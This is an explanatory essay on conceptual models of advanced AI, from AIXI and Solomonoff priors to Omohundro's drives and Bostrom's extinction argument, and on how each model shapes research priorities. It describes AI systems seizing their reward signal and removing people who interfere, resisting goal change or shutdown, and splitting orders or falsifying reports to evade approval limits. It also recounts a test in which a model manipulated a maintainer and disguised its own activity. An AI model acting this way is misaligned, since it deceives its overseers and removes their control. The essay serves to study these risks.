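# Models of Advanced AI and the Priority Given to Existential and Near-Term Harms

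## How a model of AI leads to a priority

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought, such as translating a contract or writing a program. Since about 2000, researchers have tried to work out what much more capable AI would do. They had no such system to examine, so they reasoned from conceptual models, which are simplified pictures of what an advanced AI system is and what drives its behaviour. Some writers have pictured an ideal decision-maker pursuing a goal, and others a tool, a set of separate services, a network shaped by its training, or an ordinary technology that spreads through an economy as electricity did.

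Each of these models makes some harms look likely and others remote. People who expect a goal-seeking machine cleverer than any human tend to worry about extinction, and they fund research on controlling such a machine. People who expect AI to be an ordinary technology worry more about discrimination, fraud and lost wages, which are matters for courts, regulators and employers. Much of the argument between the two groups is about how to use scarce money and researchers.

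### Agents and utility

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, uses a fuller definition from the philosopher Christian List, in which an agent has an internal record of how things are, an internal state that sets which outcomes it aims for, and the ability to act on the two together. A chess program meets this definition because it stores the position, ranks won positions above lost ones, and makes moves. List argues that a company meets it too.

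Agency comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe a system by its autonomy, its efficacy, the complexity of its goals and its generality, meaning the range of tasks it can handle. Tool AI has almost no autonomy because it reports answers or plans to a person and does not act on them itself. Some philosophers define agency much more strictly. Barandiaran and Almendros, whose work Fourie discusses, hold that an agent must maintain its own boundaries and norms as a living organism does, and they conclude that current language models are not agents. This disagreement matters little for forecasting harm, because a program that orders the wrong steel costs its owner the same money whether or not it meets a biological standard.

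Economists and computer scientists often describe an ideal agent by a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. Higher numbers go to outcomes that the agent ranks higher. Since the results of an action are usually uncertain, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the products. The sum is the action's expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

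Here *a* is an action, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(o) is its utility. Suppose a buyer is choosing between two steel suppliers. One always delivers on time, which is worth 60. The other is cheaper, so an on-time delivery from it is worth 100, but 30% of its deliveries are late, and a late delivery is worth −20. The cheaper supplier's expected utility is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−20) = 64, so an ideal agent picks it. If a late delivery would stop the factory and is worth −50, the expected utility falls to 55 and the agent picks the reliable supplier. The agent is equally competent in both cases and only its utility function has changed, which is why so much of the worry about ideal agents concerns the utility function they would have.

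### Networks and training

Real AI systems rarely contain anything so tidy. Most of the leading ones are neural networks, programs made of layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Engineers run the network on many examples, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights after each mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, gives the example of an image network whose early layers may come to detect edges and whose deeper layers combine the edges into faces.

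A transformer is a type of neural network with a mechanism called attention, which calculates how much each part of the input should count in processing the rest. In "The supplier cancelled the order because it had run out of steel", attention can link "it" to "supplier" and not to "order". A language model is a neural network, usually a transformer, that developers train to predict text. Given "The chef cooked the", it assigns a high probability to "meal" and a low one to "carpet". Developers then usually train it further to be useful. (Engineers call the trained program itself a "model", which is a different sense of the word from a conceptual model.)

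That further training often includes reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it is followed by high reward, a numerical signal that the system receives. A purchasing program might receive one point for every dollar it saves against last year's prices. Over thousands of practice orders, it becomes more likely to haggle. It may also become more likely to buy thin, weak steel if the reward does not account for quality. A system that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend is misaligned.

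Reward and utility are easy to confuse. Reward is a score given during training, while a utility function describes what an agent ranks highest, and a network trained on reward need not behave as though it had a utility function. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, accept that reinforcement learning systems typically learn to maximise expected reward. But they point out that people are not obviously utility maximisers, so human-level intelligence does not require maximising utility. They leave open whether very capable AI would come closer to doing so.

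### Severity and time

Harms from AI differ in severity and timing. Grey and Segerie (2025) grade them by severity in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. A biased hiring program or a driverless car crash harms particular people or places. A catastrophic harm affects roughly 10% of humanity but still allows recovery, as the 1918 influenza did. An existential harm is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, for instance under a worldwide dictatorship that could never be removed. Grey and Segerie stress that people would have no chance to learn from such a mistake, so any safeguard has to work in advance.

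Economic harm means losing work, income or bargaining power, or the concentration of wealth. It can fall anywhere on the scale of severity. One clerk losing a job is an individual harm, and Grey and Segerie classify mass unemployment that destabilises whole economies as a catastrophe. Using evidence published before December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

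Near-term harm is harm that AI does now or that people expect within a few years. Writers often treat it as the opposite of existential harm, although "near-term" describes timing and "existential" describes severity. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers used "near-term" and "long-term" to cover four things: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. In one of their examples, from 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used evidence about timing to dispute a claim about severity. He argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings of extinction by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superhuman AI coming soon. Confusing timing with severity also hides slow damage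 from present-day systems, such as injustices in current software that might grow into lasting inequality.

By late 2026 some forecasters expected the dates to be close as well. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, a group known for the AI 2027 scenario, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the shortest timelines among them, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

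The evidence that influenced them most came from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders cannot properly check these figures. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

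In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks have misled the forecasters. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, whereas extrapolation from benchmark scores implies tasks 33 to 41 times as long. Fast exponential growth would soon close that gap, which is only about five doublings, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world figure is growing far more slowly than the forecasts implied. This is a serious objection to the forecasting method but a weaker one to METR's estimate, because he uses hardly any data from Anthropic.

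Forecasting AI capabilities does not by itself amount to forecasting disaster, and Mowshowitz distinguishes the date a given system arrives from the date after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Still, even someone who halves the AI Futures Project's odds is left with a sizeable chance of transformative AI within a few years, and on that view an existential risk can also be a near-term one.

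### Five steps from model to priority

In his February 2021 talk *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at the AI laboratory DeepMind, discussed how a picture of AI should guide research. He divided any story of AI catastrophe into a development model, which explains how people come to build the powerful system, and a risk model, which explains how that system then causes the catastrophe. According to the talk's announcement, *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup*, he judges a piece of research by how much less likely it makes the story.

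Shah thought that the familiar stories each lacked one part. The story of a utility maximiser explained why a system would seek power and resources, but not how anyone would come to build it. On his slide, he answered the question of how likely powerful AI was to fit that description with only a shrug emoticon. Stories about neural networks explained how the system would be built, but not why it would be dangerous.

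The remedies Shah listed depended on the model of AI. For a utility maximiser, they were systems that optimise only mildly or that learn their goal from human behaviour. In his own scenario, the world changes, perhaps through a pandemic, and a network generalises badly, adapting skilfully but no longer doing what people want. The remedies he listed for this included examining the network's internals to see what it has learned and searching during training for cases where it goes wrong.

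A group of DeepMind safety researchers later filled in both parts in *Clarifying AI X-risk*. They expected developers to reach powerful AI by scaling up existing kinds of neural network and training them on human feedback. They attributed the danger to a mix of specification gaming, where a system satisfies the letter of its objective but defeats the purpose, and goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it elsewhere. They asked which route to existential catastrophe is most likely if misaligned AI does cause one. They did not address how probable such a catastrophe is, so the chain below adds that as a separate step, along with the practical decisions.

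1. The model: what the system is and what drives its behaviour.
2. The failure: what goes wrong if the model is right.
3. The estimate: how likely the failure is, and how bad.
4. The remedy: what would make it rarer or milder, and at what cost.
5. The allocation: where the next dollar or hour goes.

### One purchasing system, two models

Take a manufacturer that gives its purchasing to an AI system.

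Seen as a tool, the system reads stock levels and suppliers' quotes and recommends orders, which a manager signs. The likely failures are familiar. It invents a price or ranks small suppliers unfairly, and the manager stops checking because the recommendations are usually right. Clerks lose their jobs. These failures are frequent, but the harm from each is limited because a person must approve the orders before any money is spent. The remedies are audits, spending limits, a complaints procedure for suppliers and help for the clerks, so additional funding goes to these measures.

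If we model advanced AI as a goal-seeking agent, the failure to expect is that it will pursue instrumental goals, which are means to its target that nobody programmed. For example, a system that holds the company's passwords and works for months without supervision to cut costs by 10% might split a large order into small ones to stay under the approval limit. It might falsify a report, or obstruct an engineer who comes to change its target, because the original target would then go unmet.

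An AI system has already done something similar in testing. Fourie recounts a disclosure by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute about Mythos 5, then an unreleased Anthropic model. During a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 created fake identities, tried to manipulate a software maintainer into approving malicious code and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie calls this anecdotal evidence, which seems right, because it shows that the behaviour can occur, but not how often. If AI is understood this way, the remedies are research into what goals a system has learned, tests of whether it accepts shutdown, and limits on its access.

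Some invented figures show how the estimate decides the allocation. Suppose the tool's errors cost $1 million a year, and a $100,000 audit prevents half of them. The audit saves $5 for each dollar spent. Suppose also that the agent's failure would cost $500 million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and that $100,000 of safety research cuts that chance by a tenth. The research saves only 50 cents per dollar. If the chance of failure is instead 1 in 50, the same research saves $10 per dollar. The audit and the research save the same amount when the chance is 1 in 100, and nobody has the data to say whether the chance for a new kind of system is higher or lower than that.

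The sum also counts ruin as merely a large loss. But a bankrupt company cannot earn the money back the following year, and existential harm differs from other harms because humanity could not recover from it.

The software may be identical in the two versions. The company turns a tool into something close to an agent when it gives the software the passwords and stops reading the list, so whether an AI is a tool or an agent depends partly on what its owners choose to do.

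### Where the disagreements lie

In public debate, people usually present a model of AI together with the priorities and policies they draw from it. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with extinction, envisions superhuman AI with its own goals and wants an international agreement to halt or strictly regulate development. The investor Marc Andreessen sees AI as a source of growth and wants regulators not to obstruct it. The Distributed AI Research Institute prioritises communities that technology has marginalised and their freedom to refuse harmful systems. With only one text per camp, the comparison is an illustration rather than a survey, but it shows how closely policy can follow from a model of AI. Narayanan provides another example in *AI as Normal Technology*,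 where he expects transformative effects to take decades and recommends building resilience and encouraging adoption.

The disputes since 2000 concern different steps in the reasoning from a model of AI to a priority. The dispute about the model is over whether to picture advanced AI as AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, or as tools, services or trained networks. The dispute about the failure is over whether a goal-seeking machine would cause human extinction. Experiments on language models provide evidence about both the model and the failure. The estimate draws on surveys of experts, economists' attempts to weigh growth against extinction, and the long argument among effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, over how extinction compares with present suffering. Disagreement about the remedy includes whether action on job loss and concentrated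 power would also lower existential risk. The dispute about the allocation is over whether concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms.

Evidence cannot settle all of these. Prunkl and Whittlestone note that a person who believes in helping the worst-off first is likely to work on AI and social justice, whatever they think about speculative or extreme risks. That person and a colleague who gives future generations equal weight could agree about the model, the failure and its probability, but would still spend the next dollar differently.

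## 2000 to 2010: AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent

The steel buyer in the expected-utility example knew how often each supplier delivered late, but an agent in an unfamiliar world has no such figures. In March 2000, Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* proposed a complete rule for choosing actions without them. It combined decision theory, which picks the best action when the probabilities are known, with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which supplies probabilities for any world that a computer could simulate. Hutter named the resulting agent AIXI and argued that it was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. His 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* develops the mathematics.

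No computer can run AIXI, but people could work out from its definition what a very intelligent machine would do.

### Solomonoff's prior

A prior is the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before seeing any evidence. Solomonoff's hypotheses are computer programs. If a world follows rules that a computer could simulate, some program produces what an observer in that world would see, so a list of all programs covers every such world. A program *p* that is *l* bits long gets the weight

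w(p) = 2^(−l)

Each extra bit in a program halves its weight. Hutter explains the formula by imagining someone feeding random coin flips into a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The chance that the flips spell out a particular 3-bit program is 1 in 8, and for a 10-bit program it is 1 in 1,024. To predict what comes next, Solomonoff's method takes every program whose output begins with the observations so far and compares the total weight of the programs that produce each possible continuation.

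Solomonoff's method keeps every explanation that fits the evidence but favours short ones, a preference known as Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate this in *Universal Intelligence* with a question from an intelligence test: what follows 2, 4, 6, 8? The rule 2k, where k is a number's position in the sequence, gives 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58. Solomonoff's method keeps both rules, but it gives 58 much less weight than 10 because the polynomial needs a longer program.

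Solomonoff also proved that the method predicts well. If the observations come from some computable probability distribution, the expected squared differences between his predicted probabilities and the true ones add up to a finite total, even over an endless future. The errors must therefore eventually shrink towards zero. The total is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest description of the true distribution, plus a constant. For a world whose laws take 1,000 bits to write down, that limit is roughly 350.

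*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many settings, but rejects their use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. Solomonoff's theorem partly answers this objection, because it holds for complicated worlds as well as simple ones, although the truth about a complicated world takes longer to find.

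### The AIXI equation

AIXI deals with its world in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ. It then receives an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₖ. An AIXI that plays chess might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. Its life lasts m cycles. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version of the agent in one line:

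aₖ := arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The line is easiest to read from right to left.

- 2^(−ℓ(q)) is Solomonoff's weight. Here q is a program that describes a possible world, and ℓ(q) is its length.
- The sum over q adds the weights of the programs that fit. U is the universal machine, which runs q on AIXI's actions and produces observations and rewards. A program that contradicts what AIXI has already seen drops out of the sum, and this is how AIXI learns.
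- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward from the present cycle to the end of AIXI's life.
- Each Σ over o and r averages across the things that AIXI might see after an action.
- Each max selects the best action for a later cycle, given what AIXI would have seen by then.
- The arg max at the front returns the action itself and not the reward it would bring.

For example, AIXI might face a slot machine with two levers when only two programs fit everything it has seen. Under the 10-bit program, lever A pays 1 and lever B pays nothing. Under the 12-bit program, lever A pays nothing and lever B pays 5. The programs' weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so the shorter program counts four times as much. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

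Expected reward from A = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

Expected reward from B = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.0

AIXI pulls lever B, even though B will probably pay nothing.

If AIXI has two pulls left, it also accounts for what it will learn from the first. Pulling either lever reveals which program is true. If AIXI starts with B, there is a 20% chance that it wins 5 twice. Otherwise it wins nothing, switches to A and wins 1. The expected total is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. Starting with A gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6. An agent that had to fix both pulls in advance could expect at most 2.0, by choosing B twice. AIXI does better because the max for the second pull comes after the sum over what the first pull reveals in its formula.

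The full agent does this for infinitely many programs and for every possible sequence of actions up to the end of its life.

### A scale of intelligence

Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, worked with Hutter to turn the same ingredients into a measure of intelligence for any agent. They began with an informal definition: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is

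Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so success in simple environments counts for more.

Under this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does well in one rather complicated environment and fails in almost all others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would outrank it. A program that plans two steps ahead generally scores higher still. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. Legg and Hutter do not settle where a human would rank, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

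The measure rates how well an agent obtains reward, regardless of what the reward is for. An agent rewarded for poisoning a river can score as highly as one rewarded for cleaning it. Later arguments about extinction rely heavily on this separation between competence and aims.

By 2012 researchers had also built a cut-down, computable version of AIXI. It learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. These are very small environments, but the same program could handle all of them.

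### Seizing the source of reward

AIXI's equation assigns value only to reward. If programmers reward AIXI for curing diseases, it treats a cure only as a way to get the reward. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers a button that the programmers press whenever AIXI does something they like. AIXI would use its intelligence to gain control of the button, because that yields more reward than working out what the programmers want. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that in a working computer the reward is a number in a memory location. An agent that can write to that location can set the number itself.

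AIXI would not always seize the button. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 cycles remain and honest work brings an average reward of 0.6 per cycle, for a total of 600. A successful seizure brings a reward of 1 per cycle, for a total of 1,000, and a failed attempt brings nothing because the programmers switch the reward off. An agent with a 10% chance of success expects 100 from an attempt and keeps working, while an agent with the same goal and a 90% chance expects 900 and seizes the button. Raising the reward for honest work to 0.95 per cycle only raises the chance of success the agent needs from 60% to 95%.

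For this reason, good behaviour from a weak agent is poor evidence that a strong one will behave well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares the problem to training a bear cub with fish. The training can fail once the cub grows into a grizzly that understands its own strength, because it can take the fish from the trainer.

Hutter recognised part of the problem early. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), he wrote that a sufficiently intelligent agent might get more reward by threatening or psychologically manipulating its human teachers. He thought any intelligence superior to ours could do this, not only AIXI. His 2012 overview lists further open questions, including whether a pure reward maximiser would be friendly or psychopathic. He called it imperative to study some of these questions rigorously before releasing a robot with an AIXI brain into society.

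He was less worried about an agent that tampers with the signal directly. He thought AIXI would probably resist doing so, much as most people avoid hard drugs, because the long-term consequences would be disastrous for it. That comparison fits an agent that would neglect its own upkeep after seizing the signal. But AIXI adds up reward over its whole life, so it would gain little from a short burst of reward followed by a breakdown. A competent planner would first make sure that the supply of reward was safe, and would count people who might cut it off among the dangers.

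The problem comes from the way AIXI receives its reward, and a different design might avoid it. *Embedded Agency* describes a box inside the agent that judges what is happening and issues rewards. If the agent aims for high output from the box, it has a reason to hack the box. If the agent instead predicts the outcome of each plan and has the box judge the prediction, the box gives a low score to any plan to hack it. The second design behaves more like an agent with a utility function over outcomes than one that collects reward, but it still needs a box that judges correctly.

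### Hibbard and Yudkowsky on teaching a machine what to value

By 2006, people already disagreed about whether anyone could build such a judge. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed that a superintelligent machine should learn by reinforcement, with human happiness as its reward. It would have a built-in ability to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, used the proposal as an example of technical failure in a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes. He asked whether such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces if its code classified them as smiles.

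In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario contradictory because the machine would have to be intelligent enough to take over the galaxy, yet too stupid to tell a tiny drawing from a human face. He also accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning, a general way of stating a problem, with one primitive kind of neural network.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued the point in detail by email. Hibbard's message *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) includes long passages from Yudkowsky, who granted that a superintelligence could easily tell a drawing from a face. He worried about which one it would count as an example of happiness. He used the story of an army network that was supposed to learn to spot tanks in photographs but learned to spot cloudy days. No label on the photographs showed which difference the army cared about, so even a network the size of a planet would have made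 the same mistake if trained on the same examples.

Yudkowsky then described a machine that learns from photographs of three smiles, labeled good, and a dozen photographs of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labeled bad. It later encounters tiny smiley faces, which were not among its examples. One rule that fits all the examples classifies the faces as good, but another that fits equally well classifies them as bad. Making the machine more intelligent would not settle which rule its teacher meant.

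Hibbard replied that people agree very widely about what is human and what is not, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people about categories will learn those categories. He had already dropped the idea of built-in recognition, and in a 2004 paper he had the machine keep learning what happiness is from people's agreement. Yudkowsky thought that this only moved the problem, because a machine rewarded for agreement might build tiny loudspeakers that play "Yes! Good job!"

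Yudkowsky was right that a machine can, without contradiction, know what people mean by happiness and still pursue something else, just as a fraudster can know what a contract was meant to achieve. But Hibbard was right that Yudkowsky had not proved that reinforcement learning must fail. The smiles example shows that a wrong rule can fit the training examples, but not how often a system would learn such a rule, which depends on which rules are easiest for it to learn.

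### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that reward itself is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a screen displays a number showing how well the world is going, a camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways: it gets reward when the screen shows a high number, or it gets reward when the camera sees one. In the past the two have always happened together.

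The agent can tell these explanations apart by holding a card with a high number in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the agent was not being rewarded for the number on the screen. The reward will go up, because the equipment sets it from whatever number the camera sees. No observation can refute the hypothesis that the reward is for the signal itself.

Cohen and his co-authors base their conclusion on six assumptions:

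1. The agent can think up explanations of its surroundings at least as well as a person can.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts accordingly.
3. It has no strong built-in leaning towards the explanation that its makers intended.
4. A test to separate the two explanations costs it little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it. Taking over the supply of reward is one such achievement.
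6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents at any contest it is possible to win.

If all six hold, the agent takes control of its reward signal. It then has a reason to remove anyone who might interfere and to use all available energy to protect the signal, including energy people need to grow food, because more protection always makes an interruption slightly less likely. In an essay for The Decoder, the three researchers wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival.

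The conclusion depends on all the assumptions being true. If each has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 53%. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that the assumption about possible actions fails for a system that can do only a few things. An advanced system with internet access, however, could do a great many. The argument also concerns agents that plan for reward. AIXI does so by definition, but a network trained with reward may not. Cohen discusses that objection in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

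Cohen and colleagues also discuss five ways to avoid the problem, though they have concerns about all of them. Developers could make the agent short-sighted, so that it gains little from controlling its reward in the long term. They could train it to imitate people, make it averse to risk, or have it infer its goal from how people behave. They could also use quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random from a range of fairly good actions instead of searching for the best one. Most of these make the agent less like AIXI by weakening its drive to maximise long-term reward.

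### Which limits weaken the argument

AIXI is uncomputable because no general method can tell whether a program will eventually produce a given output or run for ever. Hutter's first paper also described a computable version that considers only programs up to *l* bits long and gives each *t* steps per cycle. It needs about t × 2^l steps per cycle. For 100-bit programs, about as long as a dozen characters of text, 2^l is roughly 10^30.

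This is a serious obstacle for an engineer but only a minor objection to the argument that such an agent would be dangerous. To seize the reward, an agent only needs to rank plans by reward and find one that works. It does not need to plan perfectly. Chess programs cannot calculate the best move in most positions, but they still beat every human player. For similar reasons, some researchers in 2026 still defended AIXI as a rough guide to trained networks. The equation cannot provide any estimate of how much computing power would be enough, so it does not help to predict when the danger would arise or how probable it is.

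The anvil problem is more fundamental. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that send it observations and rewards from outside, and the worlds they describe don't include AIXI's own calculations. AIXI therefore cannot represent the fact that it runs on a particular computer, and it might destroy itself by dropping an anvil on that computer to see what happens. *The Problem with AIXI* calls this a Cartesian error, after the philosopher René Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the body. According to the essay, this error, rather than uncomputability, makes Solomonoff's method unsuitable as a foundation for AI.

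AIXI could learn from experience to avoid some kinds of breakdown but not others. Hutter noted in 2003 that a robot whose parts wear out gradually earns less reward as they wear, so it can learn to maintain itself. A robot whose battery runs flat works perfectly until it stops, and by then it can no longer learn. Hutter concluded that such a robot would need some built-in survival skills, as animals have. People have never experienced their own death either, but they understand that their thinking depends on their bodies. AIXI has no hypothesis that its own thinking depends on a body.

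The anvil problem weakens one part of the argument that such an agent would be dangerous. An agent that cannot represent its own destruction has less reason to resist being switched off, and it may wreck itself before it becomes powerful. The problem does not affect the argument about seizing reward, because the button and the people who press it are in the outside world, which AIXI can model very well. Practical systems probably won't keep this weakness, because a robot that destroys itself is useless and its developers would try to give it an accurate picture of its own hardware. The study of such agents is called embedded agency. An agent with that picture could work out that it earns nothing after a shutdown. Later writers call this kind of reasoning instrumental convergence and made it central to the argument about extinction.

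AIXI's results also depend on the reference machine, the universal Turing machine on which Hutter measures the length of programs. In the slot-machine example, suppose a different machine needs 13 bits for the program that took 12. The weights become 8/9 and 1/9, and the expected rewards become 0.89 for lever A and 0.56 for lever B, so AIXI pulls A instead of B.

This dependence does little lasting harm to prediction. Changing the machine alters program lengths by at most a constant, and a predictor sees the true outcome at every step, so the evidence eventually outweighs poor initial beliefs. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), which Hutter co-wrote, shows that the dependence can do lasting harm to an agent, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. With an unlucky choice of machine, AIXI may start with a strong belief that any departure from its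 routine leads to zero reward forever. It then never departs from the routine, so it never learns that the belief is false. Legg and Hutter had earlier expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor, though they admitted they had no elegant solution.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* also proves that every possible behaviour is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, meaning that no other behaviour does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Even an agent that does nothing therefore has this property, which Hutter had cited as evidence of AIXI's quality.

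This dependence weakens the danger argument more than the other limits do. Nobody can prove from the equation alone that AIXI would seize its reward, because on some machines it would start out convinced that touching the button leads to disaster. A designer might also be able to change Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's third assumption, since a prior is a built-in leaning towards some explanations over others. But the designer would have to specify the intended meaning of the reward exactly enough to build it in, and Hibbard and Yudkowsky could not agree on how to do that even for a smile.

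## 2008 to 2018: The argument from goal-seeking machines to human extinction

Hutter's equation gives AIXI a reason to seize its reward, but nobody can build AIXI. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued more broadly that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, even if their goals were harmless. Over the next six years, Nick Bostrom developed this claim into an argument that a goal-seeking machine could cause human extinction.

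### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro's example was a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. He expected several further aims to follow from that one:

- Self-improvement: a better algorithm helps the robot in every later game.
- Clear goals: before the robot rewrites its own code, it has to know exactly what the new version should aim for, so it will express its goals as a utility function.
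- Goal protection: if someone changes the robot's goal to playing checkers, it will win less chess.
- Self-protection: a robot that is switched off wins no more games.
- Resources: extra computing power, energy and time help it to play better.

He called these "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. He doubted that simple barriers would be enough. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference presentation, he suggested that a robot with a built-in revulsion against changing its own code might build a second program to make the changes.

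Real chess programs don't do this. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) argues that this is because a chess program searches only the space its programmers defined, and its goal has no meaning outside that space. Stopping someone from pulling the plug is not an option within it. This is correct about chess software, and it shows that Omohundro had to assume a system that can model and act on the room, the plug and the people. The purchasing agent with the company's passwords is closer to such a system than any chess program is.

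### The coherence argument

Omohundro also assumed, for a reason taken from economics, that an advanced machine would have something like a utility function to protect. Suppose a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay $10 for each move to a preferred city. Starting in New York, the traveller pays to go to Memphis, then to Chicago, then back to New York, and has spent $30 to end up in the same place. Whoever sells the tickets can repeat this until the traveller has no money left.

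John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the general result, the expected utility theorem, in the 1940s. If an agent's preferences meet a few consistency conditions, one of which rules out such cycles, the agent behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Omohundro inferred that competition pushes agents towards this behaviour, because rivals exploit those that depart from it. He thought a self-improving machine would also remove weaknesses that no rival had yet found.

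The pressure may be weaker than he supposed. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom pointed out that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it never meets a clever bookmaker or if it refuses to bet. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also doubts that optimisation must turn agents into expected-utility maximisers, although he assumes in his proofs that they are.

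In 2018 Rohin Shah argued that we could not predict that an agent would have a dangerous goal even if we knew it was perfectly coherent, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For a robot that twitches forever, one such function assigns 1 to every complete history of the world in which the robot twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. The same argument applies to the traveller, who loses nothing by going round in circles if they value the journey. We can call the traveller exploited only if we assume that they care about money and about where they end up.

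The philosopher Dmitri Gallow makes a similar point about single choices in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He proves that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour one act and infinitely many favour the other.

So the argument must also assume that the machine ranks states of the outside world, including some far in the future. Shah accepted that engineers might build such systems because they would be useful. That is a reasonable forecast about what customers will pay for, but it doesn't show that any intelligent system must rank states this way.

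### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom set out two of the main premises in his 2012 paper and the whole argument, without numbered steps, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. John Danaher numbered the steps on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014). The version here follows his closely but adds the premise that the machine exists.

1. Superintelligence: people may build a machine much more intelligent than the best human minds in practically every field.
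2. Orthogonality: almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so the machine's goal might have nothing to do with human welfare.
3. Instrumental convergence: for a wide range of final goals, the machine would find the same means useful. Bostrom lists staying in existence, keeping its goals, improving its reasoning, perfecting its technology and acquiring resources.
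4. Decisive advantage: the first superintelligence could get far enough ahead to impose its plans on everyone else.
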